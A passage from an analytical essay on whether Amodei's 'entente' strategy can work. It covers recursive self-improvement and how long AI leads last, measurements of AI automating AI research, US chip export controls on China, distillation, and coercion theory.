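The formula leaves out two other uses of chips, running experiments and running the finished model, and both favour the leader. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on final training runs and the rest on experimental work. A side with more chips can test more ideas, so its algorithms may also improve faster. If the follower matches the leader's model but has a tenth of the chips, it can run only about a tenth as many copies. That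 is a large handicap for Amodei's "country of geniuses", and it lasts as long as the chip gap does.

### When a temporary lead would last

Recursive self-improvement is supposed to make this lead of months last. Cunningham and colleagues work out when the process would speed up by itself. Suppose algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient, which makes AI systems somewhat better and so speeds up the search for further improvements. If the rate at which researchers and AI systems find improvements rises by less than 1 per cent, growth in efficiency slows down unless someone adds more people or chips. If it rises by exactly 1 per cent, growth continues at a steady exponential rate. If it rises by more, growth gets faster and faster without additional inputs, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration.

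For two rivals on the same path, crossing that threshold means that a constant lead in time produces a growing lead in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose, for illustration, that the response is 2 per cent and the follower is four months behind. The equations then reach infinity on a particular date, so they can describe only the period before something runs out. Twelve months before the leader reaches that date, its algorithms are 1.33 times as efficient as the follower's. One month before, they are five times as efficient, although the follower is still exactly four months behind. Below the threshold, the leader's proportional advantage shrinks as both sides advance.

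Feedback alone can make a short lead matter enormously without making it any longer. To lengthen its lead in time, the leader has to get onto a faster path than its rival. More chips could make that possible by running more AI researchers, and so could more money. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI earns more, and the earnings pay for chips and data that produce better AI. They consider it self-evident that this is already happening at individual companies. Chip controls would break the loop for a Chinese company, since it couldn't spend its earnings on the best hardware. The loop can also stall in the United States, where local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

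Alternatively, the leader could use a brief advantage to stop the follower by force or sabotage. The lead would then last because the leader had stopped the follower, and recursive self-improvement would only have provided the opportunity. Amodei doesn't distinguish between these routes in his sentence.

A follower can copy a leader through distillation, which means training its own model on the better model's answers. This saves the follower much of the work of discovery. Anthropic built a defence against this into Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), customers who use the model through Anthropic's programming interface can't edit its earlier context, which Anthropic says makes large-scale copying harder. The restriction applies only to accounts created since the end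 of August. A leader could protect itself better by not selling its best model, but it would lose the revenue that pays for the next one.

A rival that stole the leader's model weights would close the gap between their models at once. Theft would be more useful under recursive self-improvement than it is today, because the stolen model could also do AI research, though the thief would still need chips to run it. Anyone can download an open-weight model without stealing it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the best closed model led the best open-weight one by only 3.3 per cent in March 2026, up from 0.5 per cent in August 2024. But these figures seem to be based on people's votes between pairs of answers, and a model that does about as well as another in such votes can still be much worse at research that takes weeks.

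The leader may also choose to slow down. OpenAI writes that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, and that it would slow or stop development if the risk became unacceptable. If the follower carries on, a four-month lead allows at most four months of delay before the follower catches up.

### How much AI speeds up AI research now

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic. In September 2026 it published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AL0 means no AI is involved. At AL4, where Claude "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5 it would work with no human in the loop. In August, 26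 per cent of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and none was at AL5. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work.

That is a steep rise in six months. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary calls the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the figures are rough, because Anthropic worked them out from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

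Even if we knew Claude's exact share of the work, we wouldn't know how fast the work is going. If 26 per cent of research time shrank to nothing and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require eliminating half of the time. This limit is known as Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has encountered it. Its engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of that code has become the bottleneck.

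Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports that the company's internal measures don't show a sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. It also says the model is "far from substituting" for Anthropic's research scientists and engineers. Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July. Neither finding rules out a smaller effect, such as a 50% increase in pace.

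METR, an outside organisation that measures what AI models can do, assessed whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research and whether AI had already done so during the model's development (METR, 2026). Its capability tests used five tasks over ten working days. Anthropic didn't pay for the evaluation, but it could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Anthropic says the testing was consistent with its own conclusion. METR had been more critical of an earlier assessment. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objected that staff surveys about AI's usefulness are hard to calibrate and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation.

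Cunningham, who works at METR, and his colleagues tried to work out how far the field is from a self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and multiply three numbers:

- **The return to research.** They assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, which makes this 1.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** They estimate this at about 6.5 from the relationship between compute and scores on the index.
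- **The effect of capability on research.** This is the proportional rise in research productivity for each extra point on the index, and they have almost no direct evidence for it.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1, so the third number has to exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 15 per cent a point. They estimate this number from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude's score had risen by 16 points since early 2025, so a fourfold gain works out at about 9 per cent a point. They think the engineers very probably overestimated, so the true figure should be even lower. But they also think it has been rising, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, likewise thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably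 not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

The 15 per cent threshold is uncertain because it assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year. The paper also lists an estimate of tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent that the survey implies. But research effort has probably also been growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to AI coding rose a hundredfold in six months. The field is probably below the threshold, but nobody has the data to say by how much.

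A METR experiment suggests that the feedback weakens quickly. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while the returns from human contributors diminished much less. If agents mainly find the easy improvements, spending more on agents will not start a runaway process.

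Cunningham and colleagues warn that if such a process did start, small differences in technical skill between companies or states could become large differences in power. Rivals might not anticipate this. Experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how likely such a process was, but CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that they concluded increasingly automated research is a potential source of "major strategic surprise".

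A military strategy needs the acceleration to be broad as well as fast. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, with rapid progress in software, mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the answer, and slower progress elsewhere. A coalition with such a lead might be far ahead in writing code, and perhaps in cyber operations, while its drones and missiles improved only as fast as its factories and test ranges allowed.

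## Whether chip export controls have kept China behind

In January 2025 Amodei said that only well-enforced export controls could prevent China from getting millions of chips. The US government has since tightened its controls, loosened them and tightened them again. The United States now has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, yet the best Chinese models seem to be only a few months behind the best American ones. The controls have probably limited China's access to chips more than the capabilities of its models.

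### What each round of controls allowed

The October 2022 rules barred the sale to China of chips that exceeded limits on both calculation speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both limits. Nvidia then made the H800, which calculates about as fast as the H100 but exchanges data more slowly, and sold it legally to Chinese customers until the rules changed.

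In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the data-exchange test, which restricted the H800 too. It now judged chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The main limit was 4,800. An H100 working with 8-bit numbers scores about 1,980 × 8, or roughly 15,800. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores about 2,400. It is slow at training, but its fast memory makes it good at running finished models.

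DeepSeek built R1 while these rules were changing, reportedly using a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. Amodei pointed out that the company probably got the H800s before the ban and that the H20s were still legal, though any H100s must have been smuggled. He took the mix as a sign that the controls were working, because without them DeepSeek would probably have had only H100s. He also wanted the US government to ban the H20.

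In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell H20s to China, which stopped sales. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales. China had cut off shipments of rare earth minerals and magnets, and according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said chip sales had to resume to get China to restart its shipments of critical materials. Amodei wanted the restriction for military reasons, but the administration was willing to lift it in exchange for these materials.

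On 8 December 2025 the administration went further and announced that it would allow sales of the H200. The chip is as fast as the H100 and has more memory, and McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls it the most powerful AI chip ever approved for China. Under a rule that followed in January 2026, officials considered applications case by case instead of presuming a refusal. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: shipments to China could not exceed half of what went to American customers, an outside tester in the United States had to check the chips, and the government collected a 25 per cent tariff.

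Between December 2025 and May 2026, chip companies sought permission to ship 3.4 million chips to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, approved about 879,000. These figures come from licence records in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Tencent's share was 150,000 and Alibaba's 75,000, and both are on the Pentagon's list of firms with alleged military links. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

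Very few of these chips reached Chinese data centres. Nobody had delivered any by May, and in July Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very small (Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, 2026). Li (2026) reported the same that month in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, while several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each (CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). Nvidia then announced that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips there in one quarter. It gave no reason (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

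The Hong Kong stockpile figure of 600,000 H200s doesn't fit well with the sales figure of $2.4 billion. CNA gives an unofficial price of about $900,000 for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. At the earlier price, about $37,500 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 64,000 chips, which is consistent with several companies getting 10,000 each. But 600,000 would cost over $22 billion. Nvidia may have charged less, and some of the chips may not yet be paid for, but the stockpile figure could also be wrong, since it comes from two unnamed people.

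A CSET researcher told TechCrunch that China had largely refused delivery of H200s even before Nvidia stopped shipping them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If this is even roughly right, Beijing did more than Washington to keep the chips out of China in 2026.

### Smuggled, rented and home-made chips

A Chinese developer can also get computing power from smugglers, foreign data centres and Huawei. Researchers add up different chips by converting them to H100 equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, as does Epoch AI. This measure leaves out memory, networking and software, so it probably overstates the performance of Chinese chips.

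Smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Part of the evidence comes from trade records, in which China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

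Smuggling on that scale seems to have weakened the controls more than Amodei expected. In his DeepSeek essay, he wrote that people can hide $1 billion of economic activity but would find it hard to hide $10 billion. He also put the cost of 50,000 Hopper chips at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each, and at that price 660,000 would cost about $13 billion. The comparison is rough, because one newer chip can count as two or more H100s and cost less for the same performance.

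Chinese companies could legally rent advanced chips for much longer than they could buy them. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that selling computing power doesn't export anything to the customer, because the chips stay where they are. A Chinese company could therefore use chips in a Malaysian data centre that it was not allowed to import.

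Nobody knows how much computing power China has rented from American cloud companies. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* subtracts what American labs rent from the roughly 16 million H100 equivalents those companies own, and arrives at a range of 670,000 to about 9 million for China. The upper figure is several times what China owns and is better read as the most China could be renting than as a best guess, but even the lower figure would add substantially to China's supply.

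The US has now tried to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through foreign subsidiaries and rented data centres. Wing's *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, from a venture capital firm, reports that since 31 May 2026 subsidiaries of Chinese companies have needed a licence to buy chips, wherever they are located. In November BIS extended the controls to renting, so suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). DeepSeek reportedly had more than 60 times as many chips when it released R1, so the limit is low enough to rule out large training runs without a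 licence.

The rule also covers chips already abroad if a data centre starts using them for Chinese customers, and operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences because of the risk that chips go on to China. The rule took effect on 19 November, so there is no evidence yet on how well it works. BIS had earlier lobbied for a law granting this power, apparently because it thought it lacked the authority, and that could help anyone who challenges the rule in court.

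Chinese companies can also buy less powerful chips that comply with the controls. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards for over $35 billion. If these cards stay under the 2023 performance limit of 4,800, they can't add more than about 900,000 H100 equivalents in total. That would still be a large addition, and the cards need no special permission. These are only orders, though, and as with the H200, they may not lead to many deliveries.

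Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, are well behind. The most powerful, the Ascend 950, delivers about half the performance of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. It also expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory.

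Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. The United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024, and Chinese makers can't yet produce enough. Wing estimates that the shortage limits Huawei to 250,000 to 300,000 chips of the 910C class in 2026, although Chinese factories could make more processors than that. Better processors are also hard to make because SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can't buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines. It has to print fine patterns in several passes with older machines, which costs more and spoils more chips.

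Developers have other reasons to prefer Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented. SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of one of DeepSeek's models, and that DeepSeek ran most of its finished models on Western hardware.

### How much computing power each side has

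According to Epoch AI's analysis of customs records, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts China's share lower, at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. It counts chips by owner and leaves out smuggled ones, which probably explains most of the difference. China's share has been falling.

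China seems to have between two and three million H100 equivalents. If 660,000 smuggled ones are a third of the total, the total is about 2 million. A companion piece from ChinaTalk estimates how much computing power China's AI industry needs for its current work and arrives at about 2.8 million. The earlier ChinaTalk piece counted supply and got nearly the same number, and the results were not compared until both estimates were finished. The demand estimate involves a lot of guesswork, as its author admits, and both estimates could be wrong and still agree by chance.

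The five largest American cloud companies own 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, by Epoch AI's count. The world total was between 15 and 20 million H100 equivalents around the end of 2025, so each of the five has between two and three million on average, about as much as all of China.

Export controls aren't the only reason Chinese AI firms have fewer chips. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they would have bought fewer chips even without the controls. But lower revenue can't be the whole explanation, because buyers in China clearly want far more chips than they can get. Companies sought licences for 3.4 million chips in six months, more than China's entire stock, and the unofficial price of H200 servers tripled in a year.

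The lag formula from the previous section gives a rough estimate of how much China would gain from additional chips. The table assumes that China starts with 2 million H100 equivalents and that each approved chip adds one more. It uses two growth rates for effective compute (g).

| Chips added | China's stock afterwards | Months gained if g = 8 | Months gained if g = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 (reportedly held in Hong Kong) | 2.6 million | 1.5 | 0.9 |
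| 879,000 (approved by May 2026) | 2.9 million | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 3.4 million (requested) | 5.4 million | 5.7 | 3.4 |

The export approvals that caused a row in Congress gained China perhaps one or two months, and the refused exports would have gained it a good deal more. This estimate overstates China's gain in that the leader keeps buying chips too, but a lab that got most of the new chips would gain more than the national average.

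### How far behind the models are

A much larger stock of chips should produce better models. The formula predicts a Chinese lag of 7 to 11 months for a sevenfold disadvantage, depending on how fast effective compute grows, but the measured gap is shorter. Epoch AI put open-weight models about four months behind the frontier in May 2026, and in July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

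Open-weight models have become a reasonable, if imperfect, stand-in for Chinese ones. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot all publish the weights of strong models. Wing reports that Chinese open-weight models went from a negligible share to a majority in usage data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. Those figures measure popularity, and low prices explain much of it, so they are weak evidence of which side has the most capable model.

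In January 2025 Amodei judged that DeepSeek-V3 came close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. The later measurements use other methods, so they can't establish that China has since narrowed the gap by several months. But they don't show the gap widening either, as he had expected. His forecast about computing power was right. He expected the controls to greatly widen the two- or threefold gap between DeepSeek and the leading American labs. Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, now has an estimated 14 times the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia.

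The gap between Chinese and American models is smaller than the gap in chips, partly because American labs don't use all of America's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that much of the world's supply goes to other purposes. For building the best model, the relevant comparison is between individual leading labs, and a Chinese company that concentrates on training may be behind by less than a factor of seven. It may also have used rented chips that the national totals leave out. Chinese labs have also become good at saving compute. SemiAnalysis mentions running many requests together and splitting the stages of a model's work between different chips.

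The measurements may also understate the American lead, for two reasons that are hard to quantify. Labs test models for weeks or months before releasing them, so a company's best internal model is usually ahead of the best one outsiders can measure. Benchmarks mostly test short tasks with clear answers, and a model that has caught up on them may still be well behind on research that takes a week.

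### Copying through distillation

American labs also attribute the small gap to Chinese companies using distillation to copy American models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this. In his essay about DeepSeek, Amodei took no position on the reports and accepted DeepSeek's account of how it had trained its models.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic also argued that the copying strengthened the case for export controls, because doing it on a large scale takes advanced chips.

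DeepSeek had already answered OpenAI's accusation in the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. It said it hadn't deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, although the web pages it collected contained text that OpenAI's models had written. Other critics replied that American labs had trained their own models on books and websites without asking permission. That is a fair complaint about the labs' indignation, but it doesn't affect whether distillation narrows the gap.

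Outsiders can't verify Anthropic's figures, and even if correct, they don't show how much the copying helped. The number of exchanges attributed to DeepSeek seems too small to explain the quality of its models. Those exchanges might still have been useful if DeepSeek chose its questions well, for example to have Claude grade answers during training. The 13 million exchanges attributed to MiniMax could be a substantial part of a training set.

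Distillation matters to the entente strategy because chip controls do little to stop it. A follower that can train on the outputs of the leader's model may stay only a few months behind, even while the difference in chips grows. It would have more trouble getting ahead this way, because the model it learns from has to exist first. If the leader kept its best model private, the follower would have to rely on its own chips, and the gap between their models might widen suddenly.

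### The case that the controls work slowly

Supporters of the controls say people looked for results too soon. Chips last for years, so the H800s that Chinese companies bought in 2023 were still useful long after the ban. Limits on chipmaking equipment take even longer to have an effect, because they mainly reduce what factories can produce years later. When a good model needed only tens of thousands of chips, a country could get enough through loopholes and smuggling. Amodei believes the controls weren't designed to stop purchases on that scale, and that they should have the most effect when a model takes millions of chips.

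The figures for computing power mostly support this. China's share has fallen, its largest reported Huawei site is small by American standards, and Huawei's output is likely to shrink further relative to Nvidia's. McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. He also criticised the H200 licences, calling it "astonishing" that more than 30 per cent of the chips went to companies the Pentagon lists as linked to the military.

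Supporters lack good evidence that the chip shortage has set back China's best models by more than a few months. The delayed DeepSeek model is one example of a setback, and there may be others that companies haven't disclosed. In January 2025, supporters could reasonably answer that the controls needed a little more time. That answer is harder to accept at the end of 2026, which is within the period Amodei's prediction covered, although the largest loopholes were open until this month.

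### The case that they backfire

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued for months that keeping American chipmakers out of China could benefit their Chinese competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made a similar case for selling the H20 in 2025. He didn't want to hand the whole Chinese market to Huawei when Nvidia could compete for it with an outdated chip. Kessler defended the H200 rule by saying that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

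Huawei has grown fast under the controls. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. *Escape Velocity*, by the technology consultancy Futurum, reports that Huawei's quarterly chip revenue rose from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion in late 2025. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because four quarters at Futurum's last figure would total almost $19 billion, well above the $12 billion Huawei reportedly expects for 2026.

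Huawei's growth supports the argument only if the American controls caused it, which is doubtful for 2026. Washington permitted sales of the H200, but Beijing kept most of the chips out, which protected Huawei's market anyway. Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China was rejecting the chips because it wanted to be independent. The Chinese government had made self-sufficiency in chips a goal by 2015, in its plan *Made in China 2025*, though the bans of 2022 and 2023 may have convinced it that relying on American suppliers was dangerous.

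Even with more customers, Huawei couldn't make many more chips in the short run, because it doesn't have enough memory for them. The backfire argument is therefore stronger over a longer period, in which Huawei can spend its profits on better designs and Chinese memory makers can improve. Futurum expects China to become self-sufficient in the newest type of high-bandwidth memory by 2028 and in AI processors in 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI doesn't expect Huawei to catch up with Nvidia before 2030. Both could be right, since a country can supply itself with chips that are several years behind the best.

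The controls also cost American companies revenue, though perhaps not much now. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the rule would have no effect on total revenue, because other customers are waiting for the chips. While Nvidia can sell everything it makes, chips that don't go to China go to other buyers, quite possibly American labs. If demand elsewhere weakened, Nvidia would lose money that now pays for research, and Huang's argument would become more persuasive.

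The controls have left China with much less computing power than it wants, and Chinese chipmakers haven't come close to filling the gap. On balance, the evidence doesn't support the claim that the controls have already backfired, but the data can't show whether they will look like a mistake in 2035.

### Late 2026 and Amodei's two worlds

Amodei predicted that in 2026 or 2027 the world would be bipolar if China could get millions of chips and unipolar if it couldn't. China as a whole now has the equivalent of two or three million H100s, which literally meets his condition for a bipolar world. But he expected several American companies to have millions each, and no Chinese company is known to have nearly that many. China is between his two cases, with enough chips to stay near the frontier but too few to match the American build-out.

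Amodei's test also depends on powerful AI. If no model meets his definition yet, neither world exists, and the question is how long China would take to follow once one does. Measurements of released models support an American lead of about four to seven months. The difference in computing power could justify a guess of up to 11 months, particularly if labs kept their best models private and the new limits on renting computing power held. Nothing in the evidence supports the three-year lead in his comparison of marines with medieval swordsmen.

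Political decisions could quickly change the lead. Beijing could let in the chips waiting in Hong Kong, or Washington could again trade its controls for something else it wants. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new American curbs among possible tests of the détente between Trump and Xi Jinping. If the controls last, the more durable American advantage may be running about seven times as many copies of a model as China can, even after Chinese models become equally good.

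## The threat: using military superiority to make rivals yield

The threat in Amodei's plan works only if China's leaders conclude that the coalition is too strong to beat and that they should stop trying. Chip controls, by contrast, limit what China can build whether or not its leaders agree. In the 2024 passage that *The Hopium Wars* quotes, the last rivals take the bargain partly to "not fight a superior foe". Amodei doesn't say who would start that fight or over what.

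### Deterring, containing and compelling

Thomas Schelling thought compellence was usually harder than deterrence. A deterrent threat can stand for decades, and it succeeds as long as the other side does nothing. A compellent threat needs a deadline, because without one the target can carry on as before while it considers its answer. The target also has to know where the demands will end. Giving in is more humiliating too, because a deterred government can claim it never planned to attack, but one that drops a policy under threat does so publicly.

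States can also contain a rival by limiting how far its power spreads, as the United States did with the Soviet Union. Containment may require force, but the rival doesn't have to agree to anything or change how it governs itself.

Amodei has had each of these aims at some point. In January 2025 he wanted to keep China from gaining military dominance, which deterrence and chip controls together might achieve. In May 2026 his company, Anthropic, similarly wrote in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* that America's task was largely to avoid squandering its advantage. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei wanted the coalition to contain autocracies but also to "limit their AI totalitarian abuses", which it could hardly do inside China without compelling or subverting the government. In June, he wanted to make "the costs of remaining outside" the coalition clear, which is compellence if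 he expects the costs to change a regime's mind and containment otherwise.

His plainest compellent demand, from the 2024 essay, is that rivals "give up competing with democracies", but it is very vague and its only deadline is "eventually". Competing could mean building warships, training AI models or selling electric cars, so a rival couldn't tell when it had given up enough.

Amodei wants the coalition to promote democracy, but he never proposes threatening a country with war until it democratises. Corr nevertheless read the whole plan as a way to democratise China. If a sympathetic American reads it that way, Chinese officials probably will too, and the Communist Party would then conclude that yielding to the coalition would include giving up power.

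### When yielding is the better choice

A simple condition, meant only as an illustration, shows what the rival has to weigh. It accepts the bargain when

B − C − qL > R

B is the value of the benefits on offer, and C is the value of what the rival gives up. The probability that the coalition later exploits the rival's weakness is q, and L is what the rival would lose if that happened. R is the value the rival expects from resisting.

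Suppose B is 40, C is 50 and L is 100, so the bargain is slightly bad for the rival even if the coalition keeps its word. Greater superiority lowers R, because the rival fares worse if it resists. It also raises q, because a stronger coalition risks less by breaking its promises. The table compares a coalition that the rival distrusts with one that it largely trusts.

| Coalition's superiority | Resisting (R) | Yielding to a distrusted coalition | Yielding to a trusted coalition |
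|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 0 | −15 (q = 5%) | −15 (q = 5%) |
| Large | −30 | −50 (q = 40%) | −20 (q = 10%) |
| Overwhelming | −60 | −90 (q = 80%) | −25 (q = 15%) |

The rival resists the distrusted coalition in every row, and by a wider margin as the coalition gets stronger. It yields to the trusted coalition once superiority is large. The rival will accept up to a 20 per cent risk of exploitation when superiority is large and up to 50 per cent when it is overwhelming. Extra strength helps the coalition only if the risk the rival perceives stays below those limits.

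The coalition could also ask for less. If C were 10 instead of 50, the rival would yield in every row, even to a coalition it distrusted.

The idea that strength undermines promises comes from research on coercion. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue that a coercing state must convince its target both that it will punish defiance and that it will hold back if the target complies. Power makes the threat more believable but the promise less so, which is why a powerful state needs a reputation for restraint. They tested this by asking a nationally representative sample of Americans about a hypothetical coercive dispute with China, and they report that the results support the theory. A survey of Americans is weak evidence of how China's leaders would act, but the reasoning behind the theory doesn't depend on the survey.

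Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the study, is among the people Amodei thanks for comments on both of his 2026 essays, but the essays offer a rival little reassurance. In June, Amodei wrote that every coalition member would keep full authority over its own affairs, but in January he had wanted democracies' intelligence services to weaken autocracies from the inside. A government that has read both essays has reason to set q fairly high.

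AI may make such promises harder to believe than most. A country that gives up territory can fortify its new border, but if AI speeds up AI research, a country that stops competing falls further behind every month, and the coalition could break its word with less and less risk. The rival would have to trust the coalition's future leaders as well as its present ones.

### What past threats achieved

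States usually make compellent threats against much weaker opponents, yet these threats often fail. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) explains the failures with a mathematical model of crisis bargaining in which the target worries that if it gives in once, others may expect it to give in again. In the model, the challenger can make up for this reputational harm with side payments or by demanding less, but its military strength makes it harder to judge how much compensation the target needs.

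One of the crises he examines is the Soviet Union's dispute with Finland in 1939. Moscow wanted land near Leningrad and a naval base, and it offered Finland about twice as much land elsewhere in return. Finland refused, despite this offer and a Soviet population more than 40 times as large as its own. It fought and lost more territory than Moscow had asked for. But its leaders had good reason to be suspicious. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases that autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following summer.

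Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) examined more than 200 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001 to test whether nuclear weapons make such threats more effective. Nuclear-armed states succeeded about 20 per cent of the time and other states about 32 per cent. Nuclear states may have made threats in harder cases, so the lower rate doesn't prove that nuclear weapons make threats less effective, but they found no nuclear advantage after adjusting for other differences between the cases.

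Stalin blockaded West Berlin when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. This is awkward for the entente strategy, because few military advantages are larger than having nuclear weapons when the other side has none.

However, Sechser and Fuhrmann's finding may not apply to Amodei's coalition, which would have far better AI than its rivals. They argue that threats work best when the challenger could simply seize what it wants and would suffer little from carrying out the threat. Nuclear weapons meet neither condition well, but drone swarms and cyberattacks might meet both. On the other hand, a threat that the challenger can carry out with little harm to itself is weak evidence of resolve, so the target may expect the challenger to give up as soon as the war brings heavy losses.

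Other research gives more support to the idea that superiority helps a state get its way. In another 2013 study, of crises between nuclear-armed states, Matthew Kroenig found that the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to prevail. Studies of explicit threats may also miss the easiest successes, because a state that knows it would lose often gives way before anyone threatens it. Amodei may be hoping that rivals will give way like this. None of the crises in either study involved a demand that a great power stop competing in a technology its whole economy would use.

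The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is probably the best-known case of successful compellence against a nuclear power. The United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union and a stronger navy in the Caribbean. But President Kennedy demanded only that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba. He also promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. In terms of the bargaining condition, he kept C small, lowered q and added to B. Amodei's 2024 bargain offers a generous B, but C is large and he says almost nothing about q.

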